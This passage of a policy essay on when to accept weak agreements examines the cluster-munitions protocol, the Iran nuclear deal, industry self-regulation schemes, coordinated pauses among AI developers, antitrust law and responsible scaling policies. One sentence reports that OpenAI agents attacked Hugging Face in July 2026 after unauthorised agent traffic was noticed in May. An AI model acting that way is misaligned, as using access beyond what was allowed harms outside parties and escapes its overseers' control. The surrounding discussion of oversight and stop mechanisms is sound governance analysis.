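Supporters emphasized how many weapons the protocol would affect. France told the conference that it would affect four to five times as many stocks as the 2008 convention alone, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). India said it would have a real impact on the states that made and held more than 85 percent of the world's cluster munitions, and would leave room for a fuller ban later. Ukraine would have had to give up over 60 percent of its 700,000 tons. Israel argued that the protocol could only be an improvement for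 states outside the 2008 convention, because they faced no limits except the general laws of war.

Opponents doubted that the draft protocol would change much. Several participants noted that American policy already met its requirements or went further, and one diplomat doubted that anyone meant to use weapons as old as those it covered. The Austrian official Alexander Kmentt said that in return, members of the 2008 convention were being asked for a "seal of approval for continued use". If he was right, the protocol would also have damaged the convention, which was the stronger agreement, because the convention could not bind the producers and, as France itself said, its political force lay in stigmatising the weapon.

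On the last afternoon, the United States tried to meet this objection by deleting the passages on use. The protocol failed after Costa Rica objected, on behalf of 50 states, that the text would no longer regulate use and would still let countries produce weapons that caused unacceptable harm.

The delegates combined their tests in different ways. Ecuador applied a minimum condition, saying that all new instruments must meet the standard of the 2008 convention. Switzerland wanted a second treaty but decided that the benefits of this one did not outweigh its weaknesses. France, which belonged to the 2008 convention, weighed much the same considerations and supported the treaty. Its ambassador, Eric Danon, called the refusal a gamble that the 2008 convention would be enough by itself.

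Fifteen years later, the convention has done well among its members. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of the 112, and the aid organisation DanChurchAid counts 42 that have destroyed their declared stocks. But the convention has not restrained the countries outside it. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. Mines Action Canada lists 18 countries, all non-members, that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. The United States announced at least seven transfers of the weapons to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Lithuania left the convention in March 2025. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, said no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before.

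Danon was therefore right that the convention would not be enough, and refusal did not bring the producers into a stronger agreement. But the protocol might not have saved many people. Russia has used both old stocks and new models in Ukraine. A ban on weapons made before 1980 might have removed some of the old ones, if Russia had ratified and obeyed it, but would have left the newer ones. Under the draft as it stood before the last afternoon, a country that ratified in 2012 could have kept using substandard newer weapons until 2024.

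The refusal was defensible, though Costa Rica exaggerated when it said the text had "no added humanitarian value". Members of the 2008 convention would keep it if they refused the protocol, so the rule's *N* was well above zero for them, and the protocol might have lowered the convention's value. A government that refused a weak AI pact on the same grounds would have no comparable agreement to rely on, because none is in force for frontier AI.

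### The Iran nuclear deal

The main measure of the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme was breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains how the deal kept it at a year or more. Natural uranium contains little of the isotope uranium-235, and centrifuges raise the share to about 90 percent for a weapon. The deal limited Iran's capacity to enrich uranium in this way. It also capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, with a uranium-235 content of 3.67 percent. These limits were to last at least ten years and start to expire in January 2026.

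President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. He wanted terms that did not expire and also covered Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and stopped the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. President Biden tried to revive the deal, but the talks collapsed in 2022 over side demands, including Iran's wish to have its Revolutionary Guards removed from the American terrorism list (The Federal's *US-Iran peace deal*). In March 2022, American officials estimated the breakout time at as little as one week, and by May 2025 it was probably less.

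In 2025 Trump demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iran refused. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June and went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Iran reaffirmed it would never acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to end its sanctions. They left enrichment to further talks of up to 60 days. Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment, which would have been a stricter limit on enrichment than the 2015 deal set. The ceasefire broke down two weeks later.

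In mid-November, inspectors still could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. India TV News' *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reported that Trump said he was "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form". Qatar was still trying to revive the talks on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

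More than eight years of holding out have therefore brought no better terms. Those who supported leaving can reply that the limits would have started to lapse in 2026 anyway, so the United States gave up something temporary. They can add that the time Iran would need for a complete weapon changed much less than the breakout time, because building the rest of the bomb takes longer than enriching the uranium. American intelligence put the time for a complete weapon at about a year in 2015. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) report in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that the estimate was nine months just before the strikes of June 2025, that the strikes raised it to a year, and that the 2026 war did not change it.

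The second point is a fair warning against relying on a single measure, especially since the breakout time covered only Iran's declared sites and American officials thought a secret site was more likely. But the period of about a year in 2015 was safer than the one in 2025. In 2015, Iran would have had to start by enriching uranium at sites that inspectors watched. By 2025 it had nearly finished that step, and the remaining work needs no large enrichment plant, so other countries might have missed its start.

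Iran had also gained experience with better centrifuges, which no deal could undo. American officials said that because of this experience, Iran's breakout time would stay below a year even if it returned to the 2015 limits. The old offer had become less valuable while the United States waited for a better one. A cap on AI training would lose value in the same way if developers found more efficient methods during the delay, since a later agreement could not make them forget those methods.

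Leaving the deal looks like a mistake on this evidence, although one outcome cannot show what the odds were in 2018. A defender could say Trump took a reasonable chance and lost, but would need some sign from 2018 that Iran was willing to offer more.

In November 2026 Iran was holding out too. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement was "if it is violated two months later and war resumes", according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. The risk he raised lowers *P*. If an agreement is worth 20 while it lasts but has a 60 percent chance of collapsing at once, *P* is 8. With the other values from the first example, the break-even *r* rises from 6.25 to about 18 percent.

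### Between yes and no

A government can often accept on condition that the others change the text, and it can use the rule to work out how much change to ask for. When *r* was 5 percent, holding out beat accepting by one point, so a review clause that raised *r* to 7 percent would have made accepting the better choice. A government in that position should name the clause it needs before it refuses the whole agreement.

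Some delegations took this approach to the cluster-munitions protocol. The United Nations record shows that one delegate at an earlier meeting asked for a clause with a roadmap from the weak text to a full ban. The Irish government told its parliament that it had been ready to negotiate a protocol compatible with and complementary to the 2008 convention (Oireachtas, 2012). Conditions like these take time to negotiate. The Americans offered their amendments on the final afternoon, and delegates had only a 50-minute break to consider them. The concession convinced almost nobody, though it might have divided the opposition a year earlier.

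Reservations narrow what a state accepts, so they are of little use to a state that thinks an agreement is too weak. But a state can attach a declaration when it signs, saying, for instance, that it does not regard anything the text leaves out as permitted. Such a declaration would have partly answered Kmentt's objection, though it probably would not have worked with the countries that wanted to keep their weapons.

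Signing while campaigning for a stronger agreement suits a government that expects to keep its influence. Australia supported both the 2008 convention and the protocol, and thought they could coexist while more countries came to accept the full ban. Ministers may lose interest once they have signed, however, and *r* may then fall without anyone intending it. A government can show that it means to keep pushing by proposing an amendment with a date or by adopting the stricter rule at home.

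States can also settle for something less binding. Before the 2011 conference, the campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Cluster munitions and the CCW* that states could adopt a political agreement with interim steps instead of a treaty. Such an agreement protects people less, but it is easier to replace and does less to legitimize whatever it leaves out. The conference ended without one. The United States said it would keep its own voluntary policy and encouraged others to do the same.

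When *r* is very uncertain, a government can sign for two years and decide again once it has seen whether the others will change their positions. This works for a pact on outside testing, where a lapse does little harm. A two-year cap on training runs into the problem with expiry dates, since developers would spend the second year preparing to race.

### Compromises to refuse whatever they gain

Under the rule for holding out, a large enough gain can outweigh any harm. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that there are some agreements nobody may make, even for the sake of peace. He calls these rotten compromises and defines them as agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation.

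Margalit otherwise favors compromise. He writes that he is after "just a peace", not "a just peace" (quoted in The New York Review of Books), and he thinks people may accept a good deal of injustice to stop a war. His prohibition is therefore narrow, and it rests on the idea that a regime of cruelty and humiliation attacks the shared humanity on which morality depends.

He describes two pictures of politics that resemble the two ways of combining tests. One is politics as economics, where people can always bargain and exchange, and the other is politics as religion, where some things are sacred and not for sale. The Key Reporter's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* explains that he thinks most of us hold both pictures. The American Constitution gave the government no power to buy land, but even Thomas Jefferson could not resist the Louisiana Purchase.

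His cases show how hard the line is to draw. He calls the Munich Agreement of 1938 rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of the territory Britain gave away, according to a review of *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* in Foreword Reviews. He finds compromise with Stalin more acceptable because Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not reject the idea of shared humanity. The reviewer in Commonweal objects that this distinction makes a rule that sounds simple ambiguous. If only some inhuman regimes are bad enough to rule out an agreement, whoever judges the agreement still has to weigh how bad the regime is.

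Margalit's prohibition clearly does not cover most weak AI agreements. A pact that tests too little or leaves out too many countries is inadequate, but it does not help a regime treat people cruelly. Neither does a warning channel with an authoritarian government, since it mainly protects people on both sides from accidents. The prohibition would apply if a government offered full inspection of its data centres in return for chips that it would use to track and imprison a minority. Margalit would refuse that bargain even if the inspections were worth more than anything else on offer.

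One objection is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the minority along with everyone else. Someone who takes that danger seriously may think it monstrous to risk everyone's death to avoid complicity in a wrong. Margalit can reply that people have excused every rotten compromise by pointing to some emergency, and that those harmed by the bargain are rarely the ones who make it. This reply is strong when the emergency is doubtful or there is another way to avert it, but much weaker if refusal would make human extinction likely. A judge who makes an exception in that case is treating the prohibition as a very heavy weight in the score rather than as an absolute rule.

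Negotiators should first try to separate the inspections from the chips. The other government also gains from avoiding an AI disaster, so it may agree to the inspections without the chips.

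## Agreements between companies

Companies can promise one another most of what governments put in treaties, such as outside tests, inspections or a pause. But companies are subject to the laws of the places where they operate. A court can enforce a contract between them, a legislature can turn their promise into a rule for the whole industry, and a competition authority can forbid the agreement.

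Companies have no borders to defend, so they worry less than governments about what an inspector might tell an enemy. They worry about trade secrets, customers and investors. A developer that delays a model loses customers and still has to pay its bills. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed deals for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale has to keep growing to pay for them.

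Employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed an open letter saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

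A shared reputation leads companies to cooperate, since the public rarely distinguishes between firms after a disaster. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and clothing brands each set up a safety scheme for this reason, but with very different rules.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

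The scheme contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and could in principle meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. It also assessed its own progress once a year, in a report that its chief executive signed. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the scheme, but it never did so in the scheme's first decade.

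In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the scheme reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same business, and then improved more slowly than non-members.

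The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully have claimed progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that membership can hide poor performance. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, a careless member gets a good reputation without the expense of being careful.

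Their evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. When they allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this problem differently, by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, but wouldn't directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction in pollution from membership. In some versions of the test, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar plants. That is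 more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6 percent.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large.

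A likely explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and frightens the neighbours of every other chemical company, while routine emissions mostly harm people who never learn where they came from. A scheme without penalties can therefore work where members already want the result and mainly lack know-how, but it probably won't work where the benefit goes to outsiders.

From 2005 the association required members to have an outside body certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either. Certifiers mainly checked whether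 companies had the right management procedures, and a company can have those without emitting less. Anyone who proposes outside audits for AI should therefore say what the auditor will measure and what happens after a bad result.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The American companies that run nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies believed that another accident at any plant could close every plant.

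Teams from INPO, which include engineers on loan from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. In 1991 they came about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. INPO then shows the results to the industry's chief executives. They must attend the meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who ran a large power company, said this meant he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant, but he was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

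A bad grade also costs money. Insurers use the institute's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium, as Camacho (2026) explains in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees calls the "gorilla in the closet", can also shut a plant. INPO has no legal authority, but King and Lenox report that it had twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown.

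Many people consider INPO the best example of an industry policing itself. The NRC's chairman told Camacho that its inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and the United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since. But the evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, when almost every firm in an industry joins at once, there are no non-members left to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, which may explain much of the safety record.

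Conditions were also unusually favourable. Government price regulation meant that operators barely competed with one another, so a company could share its mistakes without losing customers. Safety was also often profitable, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive. An AI developer that finds a fault before release may instead lose more money by delaying than by releasing the model with the fault.

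INPO keeps its reports from the public. GAO found that the regulator's inspectors had to read them but could not take copies or use them as a basis for action. In about 12 cases over two years, the regulator chose not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the regulator issue such notices anyway.

In 2002, severe corrosion was found on the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Neither the institute's inspections nor the regulator had prevented it. GAO later reported that the regulator had let the plant postpone the shutdown that revealed the corrosion. The public learned the institute's view of the case only because someone leaked its confidential report, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

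Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but in 2026 only one of nine companies in a government programme for new kinds of reactor had joined the institute's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others told Camacho that it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the regulator planned to inspect existing plants less, and its chairman justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on fear of the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it.

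### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands responded with two five-year schemes for the factories that supplied them.

More than 200 brands, mostly European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions. The agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings. If a factory refused to make repairs, every member had to stop buying from it. Members also had to make sure repairs were affordable. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

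A smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It too used outside engineers and cut off factories that would not make repairs. But unions were not parties to it, so they could not take a brand to arbitration.

By the end of its first five years, in May 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in its first inspections. The Alliance, which covered well under half as many factories, reported 93 percent when it closed that December. The higher figure does not show that the Alliance worked better, because each scheme counted repairs against its own list and the Alliance had seven more months. But the Alliance's result does make it hard to claim that arbitration was essential to the repairs. Inspection by outsiders and the threat of lost orders, which both schemes had,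 probably led to most of them.

Arbitration gave the unions leverage over the brands themselves. They brought two cases in 2016, and the brands settled, with one agreeing to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories. Independent scrutiny may also have made the Accord's figures more reliable. In 2016, labour-rights groups compared records for 175 factories covered by both schemes. They accused the Alliance of describing factories as on track when the Accord's public reports showed they were behind schedule. The groups had helped to launch the Accord, so they were not neutral, but anyone could check the reports they relied on.

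The companies that signed these schemes bought from the factories being inspected. A factory could not ignore a bad report, because its buyers had agreed in advance how to respond. Hospitals, banks and government departments could do the same for AI by agreeing to buy only from developers that pass an outside inspection.

### What an industry pact needs

The table puts the same questions to each scheme.

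| Scheme | Who inspects | Who sees the result | What a laggard loses | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | The trade association | Very little in practice | Enforce ordinary pollution law |
| INPO | The institute, with engineers from other operators | Chief executives; the regulator's inspectors may read it | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance | Shut the plant |
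| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | The public | Orders, for a factory; an arbitration award, for a brand | Enforce the award in court |
| Alliance | Outside engineers | The public, with less detail on repairs | Orders, for a factory; membership, for a brand | Little that it used |

These cases suggest four minimum conditions for a pact that asks companies to act against their commercial interest.

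An inspector the company does not control has to measure what the company does. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that checking paperwork is not enough.

For an agreement between companies to hold, the expected loss from breaking it has to exceed the gain. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model 60 days early, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching the violation. The penalty then has to be more than $2 billion. Expulsion from a trade association would cost the developer far less than that, but losing several large customers might be enough.

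An agreement between AI companies needs to cover the firms whose products customers could switch to during a delay. If it left out one strong developer, its members would lose customers to that developer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) includes every US nuclear plant operator, and its members did not compete much anyway.

An agreement between companies needs a **state backstop**, an authority that can act when a company ignores the inspector and accepts the penalty. It may be a regulator that can close a site or a court that can enforce an award. Companies have to believe that the authority would use this power, even if it rarely does.

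Developers could share newly discovered security flaws without inspectors or penalties, but a promise to delay a profitable model needs all four conditions.

To check such a promise, developers could pay into a common fund that hires one inspecting body, so that none of them could choose or dismiss its own inspector. INPO's secrecy encourages candour, while the Accord's openness lets outsiders catch mistakes. To get some of both benefits, an AI pact could send full reports to all members' chief executives and the regulator, and publish a summary with the grade. Members' contracts with cloud providers, insurers and large customers could refer to that grade. Only a government could give a regulator the power to stop a release on the inspectors' evidence.

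### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal, mentioned earlier as an example of a pact between companies, tries to remove the penalty for being the one who stops. It has five steps:

1. Developers have their most capable models tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
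3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous ability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement that commits them to pause, or all use the same auditor and agree to pause when any of its clients fails an evaluation. In the fourth version, a law requires the pause.

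The third step changes the incentives most. Suppose a developer discovers a danger that takes three months to fix. If it stops alone, it loses $3 billion, of which $2 billion is business that moves to rivals. If the rivals stop too, it loses only $1 billion. If a concealed result has a 20 percent chance of coming out, the penalty needed to deter concealment must exceed $15 billion when the developer would stop alone, but only $5 billion when its rivals would stop too.

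But every developer now also has to pause when another one fails. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing the tests in a given year, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one fails and everyone has to pause. Members will therefore prefer lenient tests and a narrow definition of "related" work. A developer that has fallen behind, however, has an incentive to trigger a pause, because it would stop the leader as well. An outside body should set the tests and confirm each failure before the notice goes out.

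The notice itself can do harm, because telling competitors that a model has a dangerous ability also tells them that the ability is achievable. The inspecting body could limit this by saying which work should stop without explaining how the model acquired the ability, though experts might still guess.

The voluntary version falls short of the four conditions because developers don't have to accept an inspector, and breaking the agreement brings no consequence except bad publicity. A shared auditor fixes the first problem. The signed agreement can add penalties, but it doesn't cover developers that don't sign. Only the legal version can meet all four conditions, and only for developers within the law's reach.

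### The antitrust problem

Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July letter but warned that a coordinated slowdown comes with "a host of eg antitrust issues". In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

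A joint pause can look like an agreement to restrict output, and good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a defendant cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The usual argument for slowing the AI race closely resembles the one the court rejected. In the United States, customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses, and the European Union can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

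Companies have a reasonable legal defense for less drastic agreements. The 1978 case concerned prices, and courts are more lenient toward private safety standards if the process for setting them is open and isn't used to exclude rivals. Developers therefore take much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model than by agreeing on when to release it. A pause would be easier to defend than a general slowdown if it applied only to a specific danger, lasted a limited time and depended on an independent body's finding, though no court has ruled on such a pause.

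The law also discourages the features that make pacts work. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another, which partly explains why Responsible Care had no penalties for its members. Companies that keep to what is clearly legal may therefore end up with a pact that states shared principles but doesn't enforce them.

Governments can remove most of the antitrust risk. Companies can legally lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and if the law orders a pause, they don't need an agreement. The Justice Department can also say in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop private lawsuits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to approve cooperation between medical suppliers, which gave them a defence against antitrust claims. An exemption for AI safety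 could work similarly.

Any antitrust exemption for these agreements should be narrow, because leading developers could agree on tests so expensive that no newcomer could afford them, or use a pause to protect their prices. The exemption could cover only pauses that an outside body orders, expire after a few years, and forbid the companies to discuss prices or customers.

### What one company can do alone

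A company can take some steps without waiting for its rivals or the government. Rosenbacke and colleagues arrange these steps in three stages: publication, which one developer can manage alone, then a contract, and finally a law. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on decision-review tools of the kind they recommend.

At the first stage, a developer publishes who can stop a training run or a release, who can overrule that person, and who answers for each important decision. For each new generation of models, it also publishes how long it takes to get from the start of training to a model that is ready for release, and how long an independent team needs for a review defined in advance. The developer also states which checks it must finish before the next major step.

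The second time is meant to show whether checking is falling behind. In the case of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit two months later.

A developer's statement counts as an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. If a developer has never tested its stop, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather it say so than describe its procedures. This standard is stricter than Responsible Care's because an outsider could later show that the answer was false.

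Publication is easy for developers because it reveals no technical secrets and delays no model, but for the same reason it may change little. Until an outside supervisor exists, the developer keeps its own clocks and can start them late. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect most developers to publish something fluent that nobody can check, and expect markets to treat the problem as solved. They rely on customers and investors to reject such answers. The clothing brands showed that buyers can do this, but they acted after a disaster and had agreed on a common standard.

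The contract at the second stage would let an outside supervisor stop a short list of actions, such as very large training runs or the release of agents outside a test environment. That goes further than the access some developers promised to outside evaluators in September 2026. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, and the developer could not dismiss them. A developer facing the loss of years of work might still withdraw or move the project abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want lenders, insurers, cloud providers and customers to require supervision, and they think lasting control will need a law.

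Under an agreement between companies, no developer has to accept binding stops alone. A minimum-participation clause would delay the stops until a set number of developers had signed. But competitors that agree to be bound together may face the same antitrust questions as in a coordinated pause, so they should ask for the government's approval before the stops take effect.

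## How "better than nothing" is used to defend weak commitments

Many weak agreements are better than nothing, which makes the phrase useful to people who want to go no further. It can be true of a promise that changes very little, or of one that takes the place of a law. People defending a weak agreement seldom need to say anything false, because they can usually make their case by applying one of the earlier tests in a convenient way.

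Several of the examples below come from responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which AI companies write for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Each developer would state what level of AI ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until it had better ones. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

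### Six ways to bend a test

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an agreement, so a defender can exaggerate how bad it would have been. Suppose companies let outsiders test new models for 30 days, and a pact would require 45. A supporter warns that competition will soon cut testing to 10 days and credits the pact with adding 35. If the chance of such a cut is only one in five, the expected baseline is 26 days and the pact adds 19. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt to the development of human-level AI, complained that proponents had presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. But seven developers, including Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, so doing nothing was no longer the alternative.

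A company can also present what it already does as a concession. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it listed the safeguards it would keep whatever its rivals did. The main ones were its "ASL-3" protections, in place since May 2025, which guard against theft of its models and against people using the models for help with chemical or biological weapons. A promise to keep a safeguard is worth something if competition might tempt the company to drop it, but the promise doesn't add a new safeguard.

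People who call an agreement a first step often do not say what the next step is. METR described responsible scaling policies as a first step, and Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, objected that nobody had shown a safety framework improving substantially within a few years. The Montreal Protocol improved that quickly, but before signing, its members had agreed on the date of the first review and on the voting rules.

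People who call stronger rules infeasible may be making them so. A trade association, for example, might tell reporters that no legislature would pass a 90-day testing law while spending millions to defeat one. Critics make a milder version of this charge against Anthropic, which cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" when it weakened its policy. A commenter under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) replied that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had helped to create that climate by dismissing a pause in his earlier writing. The charge is only partly fair, because in November 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anyone judging a partial agreement can compare a speaker's claims about feasibility with what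 that speaker lobbies for.

It is also easy to pass a test if one can rewrite it once the result is in view. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy, which includes these changes:

- In October 2024 it reported finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months.
- In May 2025, the month in which it first applied its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.
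- On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher, with a much higher one.

Each change may have had a good reason. Anthropic disclosed all three and explained that a longer interval would prevent rushed tests. But each change made the policy easier to satisfy just as it was starting to constrain the company. When the company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it, outsiders cannot tell whether a change corrects a flaw in the policy or is an excuse to weaken it.

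Finally, a voluntary promise can take the place of a law. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that discussions of safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level", and the White House Accord signed that September was voluntary too. The promises gave anyone who opposed a law an easy answer when asked what the government was doing, though this does not prove that they prevented one.

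### What the 2023 promises produced

Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. These included whether a company used outside testers to look for dangerous behaviour and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

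The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of that year. The weakest area was protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9 percent in one place, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

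Even the high scores need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no such products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret, so a company could score zero on a commitment it had kept. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The true rate of compliance could be higher or lower than 53 percent.

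The scores also don't measure how much the companies changed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the gap comes from which companies signed early rather than from the effect of signing, as with the IMF's treaty. The study is good evidence that the White House set up no way to check the promises, but weaker evidence about what the companies did in private.

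### The defence of responsible scaling policies

Supporters of RSPs knew in 2023 that the policies would not be enough. METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) argued that good policies could greatly reduce the danger but could not replace regulation.

The fullest defence came from Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on RSPs. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he called them a "robustly good compromise" with people who did not share his views. Some thought the danger was remote, some expected safety research to keep up with it, and others cared most about staying ahead of rival countries. Few of them would support an immediate pause, but all might agree to one if models reached a set level of danger. He also argued that companies could try out rules that governments would find hard to design from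 scratch.

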